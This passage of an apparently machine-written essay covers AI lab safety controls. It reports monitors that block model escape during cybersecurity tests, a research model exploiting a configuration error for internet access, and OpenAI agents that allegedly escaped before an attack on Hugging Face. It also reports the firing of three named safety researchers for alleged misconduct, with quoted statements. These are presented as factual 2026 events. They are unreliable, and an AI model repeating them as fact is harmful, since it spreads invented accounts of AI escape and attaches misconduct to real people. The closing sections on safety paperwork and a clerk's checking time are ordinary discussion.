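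After its month-long freeze on environment changes in April, Anthropic required scoring code and environments to follow an agreed specification. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could return to training. After the break-ins, the company added a program that watches cybersecurity tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic is also making it harder for reviewers to dismiss warnings.

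OpenAI announced similar monitoring in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, staff who receive a serious alert must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a good rule for busy reviewers because they can no longer keep training going simply by doing nothing. It could still fail if staff get used to calling alerts false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, an overhead that managers under pressure may later want to cut.

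OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job. Output also stops if the system itself fails, so a failure would be hard to miss, unlike a failure of Anthropic's filters on contractors' conversations.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's controls have affected its decisions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety standards. Models now have to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release. But the September incident shows that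 configuration errors still happened after the summer's repairs.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation or nuclear power, but calls that an "aspirational north star". Someone would still need to test the evidence as well as the argument, because a safety case could rest on a check that nobody performed.

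Outsiders now have more opportunity to do that. In November OpenAI began a pilot with "embedded" assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

California's attorney general takes a much harsher view of OpenAI's conduct before these changes. The November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had already escaped. No court has yet tested these allegations. If the case goes ahead, OpenAI may have to hand over records that no voluntary assessor would see.

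### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation. OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

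OpenAI has not published details of the dismissals. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Korbak says the company told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR.

The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking a story to the press and say they acted within the scope of their jobs. They write that Korbak followed the company's policies at the time, while OpenAI was still working out rules for an unprecedented investigation. They say Balesni's managers knew he was discussing commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. According to the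 letter, Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked for that access to be removed when she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, they say, she reported it within minutes.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't share without exposing the same sensitive information, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. An employer can have good reason to dismiss someone for mishandling secrets even if that person also raises safety concerns. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, nonetheless argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings show the danger of letting AI companies police themselves.

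Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other staff from speaking to outside assessors. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to say less. The letter asks OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if the company was right to fire all three. SB 53 might not protect such conversations, because it doesn't list outside evaluators like METR among its recipients.

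The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. OpenAI had not ended that work by November, when it announced METR as one of its assessors. It is harder to know how freely employees will talk to those assessors.

### More rules, more paperwork

Nearly every remedy here adds a form, a log, a test or a review. Overworked clerks may skim the new form too.

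Rae and Provan (2019) give this objection a theoretical basis in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. They use "safety work" to mean what organisations do in the name of safety, such as risk assessments, audits and meetings. The "safety of work" is how well the job protects people from harm. They argue that safety work often survives because it reassures managers, clients and regulators, whether or not it prevents accidents. If the appeals office responds to a bad summary by adding a second box marked "I confirm that I made the comparison", it adds safety work without reducing the forty summaries the clerk has to check.

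Rae and Provan do not show how much safety work is useless, and reassurance can have practical value. A claimant, for example, has good reason to want a record of who checked the case. Their distinction is most useful for testing each new control by asking what somebody will do differently because of it. Holding back a model after a safety review passes that test, and so does redesigning a door plug so that missing bolts are visible.

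Barkett and colleagues also doubt that new rules alone will help, since NASA drifted while following its rules. They propose that companies answer safety objections in writing and give the power to stop a release to people outside the chain of managers who want to ship. They also propose that companies imagine before each release that the product has failed, and work out which decisions could have caused the failure. These measures create documents too, but an engineer who gets a written answer at least knows that someone read the objection.

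Sometimes the best way to get an important step done is to remove a useless one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clerk's 25-minute comparison has two parts. Checking names, dates and addresses takes 10 minutes and catches nothing, because other software already verifies them. Checking the medical evidence takes 15 minutes and catches 1.8 serious errors in every 100 summaries. The clerk has only 15 minutes per summary.

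| What the manager does | What the clerk does | Serious errors caught per 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Insists on both parts | Spreads the time evenly and completes 60% of each | About 1.1 |
| Drops the useless part | Checks all the medical evidence | 1.8 |
| Insists on both parts and hires more staff | Completes both | 1.8 |

Dropping the useless part works as well as hiring more staff and costs nothing. Enforcing both parts without giving clerks more time is worse. In practice, clerks might spend even longer on the names and dates, which are easier to check.

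It is hard to know which steps are useless. The office could drop a step for a random half of its summaries, plant errors that the step ought to catch, and see whether anything else catches them. Without such a trial, a step that prevents a rare disaster is easy to mistake for a useless one. If a step catches one serious error in every 10,000 summaries, a clerk who handles forty a day will see it work about once a year.

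Managers also have a personal reason to keep useless steps. Few people will thank them for removing one, and people are likely to blame them if something later goes wrong. But if they leave the decision to the clerk, the clerk may drop the wrong step without the adjudicator knowing.
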